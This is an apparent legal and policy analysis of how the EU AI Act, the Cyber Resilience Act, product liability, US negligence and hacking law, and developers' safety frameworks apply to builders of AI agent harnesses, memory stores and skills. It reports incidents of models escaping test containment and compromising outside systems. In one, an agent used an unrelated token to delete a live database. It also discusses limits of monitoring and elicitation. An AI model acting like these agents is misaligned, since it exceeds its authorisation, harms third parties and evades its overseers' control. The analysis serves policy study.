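The AI Act's duties on large-scale harm fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties extend to what happens when other people turn the model into an agent, which the EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers in more detail. None of the five builders is such a provider in its ordinary business. The security-testing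 company could become one by using a model whose developer had excluded the EU, or by training a model heavily enough.

Otherwise, the Act does not require any of the five to measure how much its software adds to a model's abilities. The security company need not compare its harness with the best free one before selling it. If it runs the comparison and finds a large net gain, it need not publish the result or send it to the AI Office or the upstream developer. Orrick notes that even companies that modify a model have no duty under the Act to pass information upstream, and advises model providers to obtain it by contract. Article 25(4) does require some suppliers to share information, but only with the provider of a high-risk system and only to help that provider comply.

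The Act is more useful to authorities once something has gone wrong. In the attack on electricity suppliers described earlier, the upstream developer would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office if its model had systemic risk. The security company would not have the reporting duty specific to providers of high-risk systems. But Meyers and colleagues point out that the EU's general market surveillance rules also apply to AI systems, and require providers to report suspected risks and cooperate with investigations. The security company might therefore have to inform a national authority once it learned that its harness had made the attack possible, which is more than California, New York or Illinois would require of it. EU laws on product security and liability for defective products could also apply.

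## Whether developers' safety frameworks and terms of use cover outside builders

The laws leave most duties with upstream developers, so much depends on how those developers treat the software that other people add to their models. When a developer tests a model, it can assume that outsiders will build strong harnesses for it. It can bind builders by contract before giving them access, monitor what passes through its servers, and cut off customers who misuse the model. If all this worked well, the law might not need to impose duties on builders themselves.

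### Harnesses in the companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it will apply. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, but the best-known frameworks are older than the law and partly separate from it. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in other documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A state therefore can't necessarily enforce a promise made in a company's voluntary framework.

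OpenAI explicitly addresses other people's software in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Testers run a variant of the model that almost never refuses in the best harnesses available at the time, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result of "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a minimum, in a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It treated GPT-5's results the same way.

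OpenAI also takes tools into account when it assigns danger levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its model Astra as Critical for hacking because "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Critical is the highest level, so a better outside harness cannot raise Astra's rating. Outside harnesses matter more for a model that tested just below a threshold, since a modest gain could put it over the threshold without OpenAI knowing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework, but a new version does not appear to have come out by early December.

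Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a document the company has revised several times since 2024. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company undertook to test models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build with them. It set alert thresholds below the dangerous capability levels to leave a safety margin, since a model that reaches a threshold might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Later versions build on the same early-warning tests (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 adds "tracked" capability levels in some domains. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

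Anthropic's framework has become less specific over time. The first version, in 2023, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, and promised a full reassessment once six months' worth of improvements made after training had accumulated. The main text of the current version, from July 2026, mentions neither harnesses nor elicitation. There, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but does not specify a method.

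Anthropic's testers may still use very strong harnesses, but outsiders have less to hold the company to. Even detailed rules did not guarantee good elicitation. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

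The current policy also sets no threshold for hacking, a gap that matters for the security-testing company. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover at least these threats, and Anthropic can add hacking if it chooses. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that a misaligned model is less likely to cause catastrophic harm in customers' hands than inside Anthropic, and that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports as valuable but points out that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

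### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes into more detail on outside harnesses. The Code, published in July 2025, gives providers of models with systemic risk a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Appendix 1.3 of the chapter counts a model's access to tools, its interactions with other AI systems and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk, and a harness strongly influences all three.

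Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum for elicitation. Signatories must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the way people are likely to use it, with an equivalent harness and tools. To work out the likely uses, they must consider products that somebody plans to build on the model. They must also consider existing products on similar models that they know about, unless they can rule out a similar use of the new one. OpenClaw is famous, so a signatory would struggle to justify testing a new model without something equivalent. The security-testing company's harness would probably count only if the developer knew enough about it to imitate it.

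Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, taking into account how the provider releases the model. Its examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, limiting API access to vetted users, and techniques for making networks of agents safer, such as ways to identify which model an agent runs on. When vetting a security-testing company, a signatory could ask about its harness before granting access, but the Code does not require it to ask and places no duties on the builder.

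The frameworks also differ in when a developer has to look at a model again:

| Framework | Regular reassessment | Other triggers | Would a new outside harness be a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months, for all publicly deployed models | Releasing a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Not by itself, but the next regular report would cover the model |
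| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval | Releasing a frontier model; a major change in how OpenAI offers an existing one, such as releasing its weights | Only if OpenAI decides to reassess |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests of its most powerful models | A model that may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones | Only through the next regular test |
| EU Code of Practice | At least every 6 months for a signatory's most capable models | A material change in the model's tools, use or integration into products; serious incidents; better test methods | Yes, if it materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable |

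The triggers in Measure 7.6 of the Code partly cover outside harnesses that appear after a model's release, where the American laws have a gap. But a signatory only has to act on reasons it becomes aware of, and a builder with a private harness has no duty to tell the signatory about it.

### The argument that developers' tests are enough

Some would say that builders don't need separate duties because the developer already tests its model in a strong harness, adds a margin for what the tests missed, and chooses safeguards based on both. Many of those safeguards work inside the model or on the developer's servers, so they apply whichever harness a customer uses. On this view, a builder that ran its own tests would learn nothing the developer had not already allowed for.

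In the notation used earlier, P(H) is the share of tasks that the model completes in harness H. Write D for the developer's own harness and m for its safety margin. The developer has covered an outside harness if:

P(D) + m ≥ P(H)

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stricter safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of simulated break-ins. The model completes 30% in the developer's own harness. The developer adds a margin of 10 points to allow for better harnesses and, because 40% is still below the threshold, releases the model with ordinary safeguards. The margin is large enough if an outside harness raises the score to 38%. But if one raises it to 55%, the developer has released a model that needed stricter safeguards by the developer's own standard.

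The inequality probably holds most of the time for popular free harnesses, because the developer can download them and run them for as long as it likes. The best free harnesses perform about equally well on ordinary tasks, so testing with any good one should give results close to those of the others. The Code of Practice also requires a margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, though it doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

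Private harnesses are a much harder case because the developer cannot download the security-testing company's software. XBOW's experience with GPT-5 suggests that a specialised harness can bring out hacking ability that a developer's tests miss. A fixed margin doesn't solve this, because nobody can say how large it should be without measuring a private harness at least once. Every prompt the harness assembles goes to the developer's servers, so with permission to study those prompts, the developer could reconstruct some of the harness's methods. It would not see the code that controls when to retry, which results to discard and how to divide the work.

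Testing for a model's maximum capabilities can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A developer that tests with stronger harnesses needs stronger containment, and a cautious one might reasonably stop short of the strongest harness it could build.

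Memory poses a different problem because it keeps growing after testing ends. A developer that tested with an empty memory would miss gains like those in the video-game experiment. It could fill a test memory with invented notes, but it would have to guess what an agent learns from a year of specialised work. Retesting every six months helps only if the testers also update the memory. Reading prompts would not show a developer everything stored in a hosted memory service, because the service returns only the notes that seem relevant to each request.

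After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people hold, so the margin set before release has to last for as long as anyone uses the model. Users can train the model further to remove its refusals and then put it in any harness that appears in later years. Newer free models may eventually overtake the old one, which would then add little to what an attacker could do anyway, even in an excellent harness. This doesn't reduce the risk in the first months after release.

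Even when builders rent a model, the developer's safeguards can restrict security-testing companies much less than others. Anthropic's real-time safeguards can block hacking requests, but its *Usage Policy* lets professional users apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program, and a security-testing company is an obvious candidate. The builder most likely to own a harness that adds capability may therefore also be one for which the developer has relaxed its blocks. Relaxing them is reasonable because defenders need the model to find flaws before attackers do. The developer could also require information about the harness in return, and the application process would be a natural place to start.

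The argument is therefore fairly strong for OpenClaw and other popular free harnesses running on a rented model, but much weaker for private harnesses and open weights. It also concerns only testing, and even a developer with a perfect safety margin would depend on others to report an attack on a client's network. OpenAI has asked governments to require model developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would benefit from sharing the burden, but its proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that duties on model developers are enough.

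### Contract terms for people who build agents

A developer that sells access to its model can set conditions on its use. Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including businesses that use the API, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider and end users of other companies' products built on Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version that took effect on November 12, with examples that reflect Claude's longer and more independent work.

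Anthropic's central rule for builders is that users must ensure that agents they "build or deploy" follow the policy, including in what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. A builder is therefore still responsible for a break-in if the model chose the commands. The policy forbids exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, and building automated tools to compromise many systems that way. It allows authorised testing, so the security-testing company can operate as long as its clients have the right to approve each target.

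Some terms of use overlap with the EU's postponed high-risk rules, but the terms already apply. If the owner of the small firm uses OpenClaw with Claude to rank job applicants, Anthropic requires that a qualified person review the ranking before anyone acts on it and that the applicants be told AI helped produce it. Anthropic's policy also bars customers from using Claude's outputs to train another model without permission, which would restrict a harness builder that wanted to train models, as Cursor has. Saving Claude's notes in a memory store probably does not count as training.

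None of these terms requires a builder to measure how much its harness improves Claude's performance or to tell Anthropic the result. The security-testing company could double Claude's success rate against authorised targets without telling Anthropic and still comply. The policy restricts uses, so a harness that makes the model much better at a permitted use does not breach it.

If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, slow down or limit the service, or suspend or end access. It can do this much faster than a court case could be resolved. Losing access is a serious threat to a company whose product runs only on Claude, but much less so to one that can switch models by changing a setting. Anthropic also decides whether to enforce or relax the terms, and it may agree different restrictions with some government customers. The victim of an attack normally could not sue under the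 terms because they are a contract between two other parties.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw in April 2026

The clearest recent case of a developer restricting an outside harness had little to do with safety. Many people ran OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which cost far less than paying for each API call. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw use under these subscriptions and began charging for it separately. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, and that Anthropic planned to extend the restriction to all third-party harnesses within weeks.

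Anthropic told customers in an email that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI two months earlier, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Both sides had commercial interests. Heavy automated use of a flat-rate plan can cost more than the plan brings in, but Anthropic also sells a harness that competes with OpenClaw.

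Anthropic let people keep using OpenClaw with Claude at a higher price, and the agents could do just as much as before. Still, the episode shows that a developer can single out a harness and change the terms for thousands of its users at once, without needing its contributors' agreement.

The current rules are more general. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page tells developers of outside products to use API keys, and forbids them to offer Claude subscription logins in their own applications or to route requests through their users' plans without permission. Anthropic may enforce these restrictions without notice. Its Usage Policy also prohibits services that provide unauthorised access to Claude by misrepresenting which product or client is making a request. Correctly identifying the product or client helps Anthropic bill correctly, and would help it notice that one harness was behind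 a series of attacks.

### People outside the contract

Contracts bind the people who make them, and many builders have no contract with the upstream developer. Someone who writes a skill and posts it on skills.sh may never have used Claude. The skill's text ends up in a prompt, but the user's harness sends it, so the user submits the input. If the skill directs an agent to break into a neighbour's network, Anthropic can suspend the user, but an author who has never used Claude has no account to close.

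An author who wrote or tested a skill with Claude, however, was a user at the time and had to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic also requires software in its own directories to meet a separate directory policy, so it can remove a skill listed there, but it cannot remove skills from skills.sh or ClawHub. OpenClaw's contributors are in much the same position as skill authors. Publishing code that can call Claude does not make them responsible to Anthropic for everyone who runs it, although each user who connects an API key accepts the terms. LangChain has no obligations to Anthropic merely because a stranger uses its free library, but it has a customer's obligations whenever it calls Claude for its own products.

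Licences for open-weight models can prohibit certain uses, but many are permissive, and even a strict one is hard to enforce. The developer usually doesn't know who is running the model or for what purpose. A user who breaks the licence still has a working copy, so the developer would have to find that person and go to court, whereas an API provider could cut off access.

### Monitoring by the developer

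Monitoring can catch some of what testing and contracts miss. Anthropic has a team that looks for breaches of its policy. When it revised that policy, it drew on misuse it had observed over the previous year, including influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. A developer that notices an unusually effective harness in its traffic could retest the model with a similar one. This is the most plausible way for a private harness to influence the developer's assessment without the builder's help.

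But some customers do not want the developer to store their prompts after processing them. Banks and hospitals, for example, may ask for this arrangement, called zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes how this conflicts with detecting misuse. Some attackers steal a business customer's login, which Anthropic finds hard to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. Its planned solution, announced in September, would store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and still check for misuse. In the meantime, eligible customers could have zero data retention on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

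The stolen login in the earlier attack on electricity suppliers is this kind of case. Better monitoring might have caught the attack over the weekend if it looked different from the security company's normal work. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%. And monitoring doesn't work for an open-weight model running on somebody else's hardware.

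### Safety information from the builders themselves

Builders could fill some of these gaps voluntarily by publishing their own safety frameworks and test results, but few seem to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms for automating office work. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

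Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Upstream developers made all four, so none of the highly autonomous agents from independent builders had such an evaluation.

The figures cover what companies had disclosed by the end of 2025, and a builder may run tests it never publishes. The index also covers finished agents, so it has little information on frameworks, memory services or skills. ClawHub's security scans are more than many builders offer, but they check for malicious or unsafe code, and a skill with neither could still make a model much better at something dangerous.

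## Security, product liability and computer-crime law that applies to any software maker

Anyone who builds harnesses, memory stores or skills is a software maker, so laws on security flaws, defective products, negligence and hacking apply to them regardless of who trained the underlying model.

### Manufacturers and stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements start on December 11, 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, sell the product without known exploitable flaws and fix flaws found later.

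Under the European Union's Act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". The Act applies only to commercial supply, which excludes much free software. An open-source steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. Article 24 mainly requires them to have a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities.

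| Builder | Likely role | Reason | Start of reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Manufacturer | It sells a platform around its free libraries | September 11, 2026 |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Steward, or outside the Act | It is a nonprofit that lives on donations and sells nothing | If a steward, probably December 11, 2027 |
| Security-testing company | Manufacturer | It licenses software under its own name | September 11, 2026 |

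LangChain's position is debatable under the Cyber Resilience Act, as it is under the AI Act, because a paid platform can make free libraries commercial under both. LangChain could argue that it is only a steward of the libraries, since the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble says stewards can include organisations that publish open-source software in a business context. But a manufacturer cannot be the steward of its own product, so this argument works only if LangChain doesn't monetise the libraries.

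The foundation is in a better position. According to the preamble, accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not a commercial activity, and neither is a nonprofit's development of open-source software if all its earnings after costs go to its nonprofit aims. OpenAI's support for the project does not change this by itself. The foundation is a steward only if OpenClaw is ultimately intended for commercial use, for example inside other companies' paid products. If OpenClaw is only an assistant that people install for themselves, the foundation may have no duties. OpenClaw's volunteers have no duties in either case, because the Act exempts people who contribute code to open-source products that are not their responsibility.

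The December 2027 date for stewards follows from the Act's wording, which lists the reporting article among the provisions that apply early but not the article that extends it to stewards. A cautious foundation would start reporting before that date.

### Reporting within 24 hours

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that a malicious actor has exploited in somebody's system without permission. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. It sends both kinds of report to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report, within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The manufacturer must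 also tell affected users.

In the attack on electricity suppliers described earlier, the security-testing company learned on day 3 what its harness had done and kept quiet. Under these deadlines, if the company sold the harness in the EU and the intruder had stolen the client's login through a flaw in the harness, the company would have had to send a warning by day 4, five weeks before investigators contacted the upstream developer. If the intruder had instead tricked an employee into revealing a password, there might have been no flaw in the harness to report, although the theft could still have counted as a severe incident.

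In both versions, the report would be about how the intruder got in. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw "of a product", so a harness's exceptional ability to break into other people's networks is not a vulnerability. An agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page arguably is one, because outsiders can use it to take control of the agent.

Manufacturers also have to check the components they build into their products, including free ones. If the security-testing company uses LangChain's library, it should check whether the library gets regular security updates and appears in public lists of known vulnerabilities, and it should tell LangChain about any flaw it finds. The upstream developer's servers, which run the rented model, are probably not part of the product, because the Act covers remote data processing only when the manufacturer designed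 it or had it designed. An open-weight model shipped inside the harness probably would be a component, so the company would have to check it.

A manufacturer that breaches the main requirements or the reporting duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stewards cannot be fined. The Act does not treat hosting software in an open repository as supplying it, which helps a directory like skills.sh. Purely online services, such as the hosted memory company's, mostly come under a separate cybersecurity law, the NIS 2 Directive.

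### Defective software in the EU

Under EU product liability rules, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026.

The European Union makes clear in the preamble that software is a product whether it runs on a device or reaches the user as an online service. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, as does the provider of an AI system as defined in the AI Act. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". Skills are hard to classify under these rules. A skill that consists only of prose looks like information, but one with scripts that run on the user's machine is much closer to software.

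Component makers can be liable too. Suppose a company in Lyon sells a home assistant that depends on the hosted memory service. The service returns another customer's note, and the assistant follows it and deletes a family's photo archive. The family can claim from the assistant's maker because the product was not as safe as people were entitled to expect. It can also claim from the memory service, because a defect in the service made the assistant defective and the assistant's maker had chosen to connect the two. Either company may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other.

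If the faulty part had been free software supplied outside any commercial activity, its developers would be exempt, but the company that built it into a paid product would not. The exemption therefore protects the OpenClaw Foundation much better than it protects LangChain.

Several of the directive's rules help people who bring claims over complicated software. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could lead to both a fine under that act and liability under the directive. In judging a defect, the court also considers the product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker may be liable for harm caused by memory the product gains later.

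A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The manufacturer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. A manufacturer that skipped a feasible test would therefore have trouble using the defence, which gives manufacturers a modest reason to test.

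But only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The family could recover the cost of restoring its photos, but the electricity suppliers and the small firm whose backups OpenClaw deleted could recover nothing under this law.

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. An individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country is late, its residents may have to rely on the older national rules until parliament acts. Courts would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can. Families in two countries could therefore have different claims over the same assistant for a while.

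### Negligence and defective design in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from state courts, and it varies. Ramakrishnan argues in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article that this law will largely govern frontier AI until stronger regulation arrives. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) found that companies offering agents mostly get their models from outside providers, so one accident can easily involve several companies.

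To win a negligence claim, an injured party must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put the test of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the formula captures the reasoning.

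A design-defect claim concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that agents complicate it because they are software.

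The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, limits the liability of component makers. They are liable if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Otherwise, someone who sells a sound component is not liable if the customer builds something dangerous with it.

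### A hotel's deleted bookings

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident in which a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem while working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent found a token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS was the agent's user, so it had contracts with at least some of the companies involved, which a stranger harmed by an agent would not have.

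Suppose a travel agency uses LangChain's library to build an agent that tidies up its cloud storage. The agency rents a frontier model and installs a free skill from a public registry. The skill includes the line "if permission is denied, try other available logins". A former contractor left a file on the agency's server with a login for a hotel that the agency has never dealt with. The agent uses it to get in and deletes the hotel's bookings. The hotel spends $60,000 restoring its data and loses $240,000 in business.

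| Defendant | What the hotel would have to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | A reasonable firm would have required approval before the agent deleted anything | It did not know the login existed |
| Author of the skill | The line about other logins was careless, and the agent used the hotel's login because of it | The agency chose to run the skill unsupervised |
| LangChain | The library was unsafe in itself, or LangChain helped to design the agent | It supplied a sound general-purpose part |
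| Upstream developer | Better training or safeguards would have stopped the model from using a stranger's login, and a reasonable developer would have added them | The model followed instructions that its customer supplied |

The claim against the travel agency is the easiest to make. Its agent could delete storage without approval, an approval step would have been very easy to add, and after the PocketOS incident the agency could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen an agent using a stray login. In California, at least, it also can't argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously, because AB 316 bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system (Srinivasan, 2026). The law covers builders as well as users, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

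The claim against the skill's author is fairly strong on the facts, but the author may be anonymous or have no money. The hotel would probably have to rely on negligence, since strict product liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, and a volunteer usually is not. It is also unclear whether text is a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that the contents of a book were not a product, but suggested that software might be. The case was brought by two people who had been poisoned after relying on a mushroom guide. A skill is a set of written instructions for a machine, so a court could compare it to a book or to software.

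LangChain would probably win if the agency had only downloaded its library. The hotel's best argument would be that the library allowed deletions without approval by default and that a safer default was easy to provide. LangChain's position would be weaker if its engineers had helped design the agent, or if it had run the agent on its own platform and ignored warnings in the logs. The library's licence disclaims liability, but the hotel never accepted it.

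The hotel's claim against the upstream developer would need evidence about how the model was trained and what the developer knew. The hotel would have a much better case if the developer had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and done little about it.

Proving cause is harder with agents than with ladders. Liu and Han found that rerunning an unchanged agent can change the outcome, so if the hotel ran the agent once with the line about other logins and once without it, the results would prove little. If the agent used the stray login in 18 of 20 runs with the line and 1 of 20 without it, that would be good evidence against the author. The test requires the same version of the model, which the upstream developer may have withdrawn by the trial.

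Recovery also depends on the kind of loss. American courts often refuse to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, as opposed to injury or property damage, and they disagree about whether deleting data damages property. The hotel might therefore recover the full $300,000 in one court and have its claims against all four defendants dismissed in another.

If the hotel wins, a jury might put 65% of the fault on the travel agency ($195,000), 25% on the skill's author ($75,000) and 10% on the upstream developer ($30,000). In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the hotel would be left $75,000 short if the author had no money. In California, the hotel could generally collect its entire economic loss from any of the three, so even a 10% share is a serious risk for a rich company.

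### Which person "accesses" a computer?

The hotel might also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information, and it lets some victims sue. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied it to an AI agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to do so while the case continued.

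The appeals court lifted that order. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or company, and the court said that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court added that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. On September 10 the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

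The ruling is good news for most builders. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn't Violate the CFAA*, welcomed it on behalf of a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity. OpenClaw's contributors and LangChain have much less to do with what a stranger's agent does than Perplexity, whose servers sent the assistant instructions throughout the task. By the same reasoning, they are even less likely to be the ones gaining access.

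But the judges decided very little beyond those facts. They left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access, and whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under tort law, which covers negligence and similar civil wrongs. The first question matters to the security-testing company because a court could well find that it had accessed the targets if its staff chose them and ran the harness from its own servers.

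The ruling also involved a user who had deliberately sent the agent to Amazon, whereas no one at the travel agency, LangChain or the upstream developer told the agent to enter the hotel's account. Masnick (2026), on the news site Techdirt, discusses the same difficulty with the Hugging Face break-in described earlier and with Anthropic's models, which broke into outside systems after a configuration error left a supposed simulation connected to the real world. He reports a general consensus that hacking charges are unlikely, partly because the law requires intent and no human had decided to break in.

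A malicious skill would be easier to prosecute. Masnick compares the Perplexity case with that of Robert Morris, who was convicted after releasing a self-spreading program in 1988. Morris acted alone, while Comet's users chose where to send their agents. Someone who hides an attack in a skill looks more like Morris, because the person who installs the skill doesn't know what it will do. The statute separately punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, an offence the Perplexity ruling did not address.

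The statute also bars victims from suing under it for negligent software design, so the hotel would have to bring its claim against LangChain under ordinary state law.

### Proposals to change liability

Several recent proposals start from the view that existing law does not cover agents well. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills. By contrast, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI largely fits traditional liability rules.

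In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's earlier essay, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identified two weaknesses in current law: claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. It proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and more flexible punitive damages. This approach could affect builders as well as upstream developers. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Weil discussed how to divide responsibility among model makers, application developers and users.

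The disagreement over strict liability depends largely on whether careful companies can make agents safe. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. In that case, a careful company would pay nothing and the hotel would bear the loss. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as flexible enough to apply to new technology. For builders, much would depend on who counted as having caused the harm. Strict liability seems reasonable for the security-testing company, which knows its customers and charges for a dangerous product, but it would be harsh on LangChain if it covered every agent that strangers build with a free library.

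*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, December 2, 2026) finds important gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Closing them would mainly affect upstream developers, but it might also help builders, since a hotel that could recover damages from the upstream developer would have less reason to pursue the maker of a framework.

UK regulators said in a joint statement in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its deployer's responsibility. This fits the general position described in Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, that an agent is not a legal person in most jurisdictions and can't be sued, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company. The regulators' statement applies to deployers such as the travel agency, the owner of the small firm, and the security-testing company when it uses its own harness on a client's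 network. It does not apply to OpenClaw's contributors merely because they published the code.

### Incentives to test before harm occurs

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the case for relying on liability. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and test for them before release, even if no regulator tells it to. This argument is plausible for losses the company could afford to pay, like the hotel's $300,000, but much less convincing for a catastrophe.

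Suppose the security-testing company could spend $200,000 to measure what its harness adds to a model and restrict access accordingly, and that this would prevent an attack that otherwise has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $1.2 billion in losses. The test is worthwhile under Hand's formula because the expected loss, P × L, is $600,000, more than the test costs. But if the company has only $20 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is just $10,000. Skipping the test would therefore be cheaper for its owners, even though a court could later find the company negligent for doing so.

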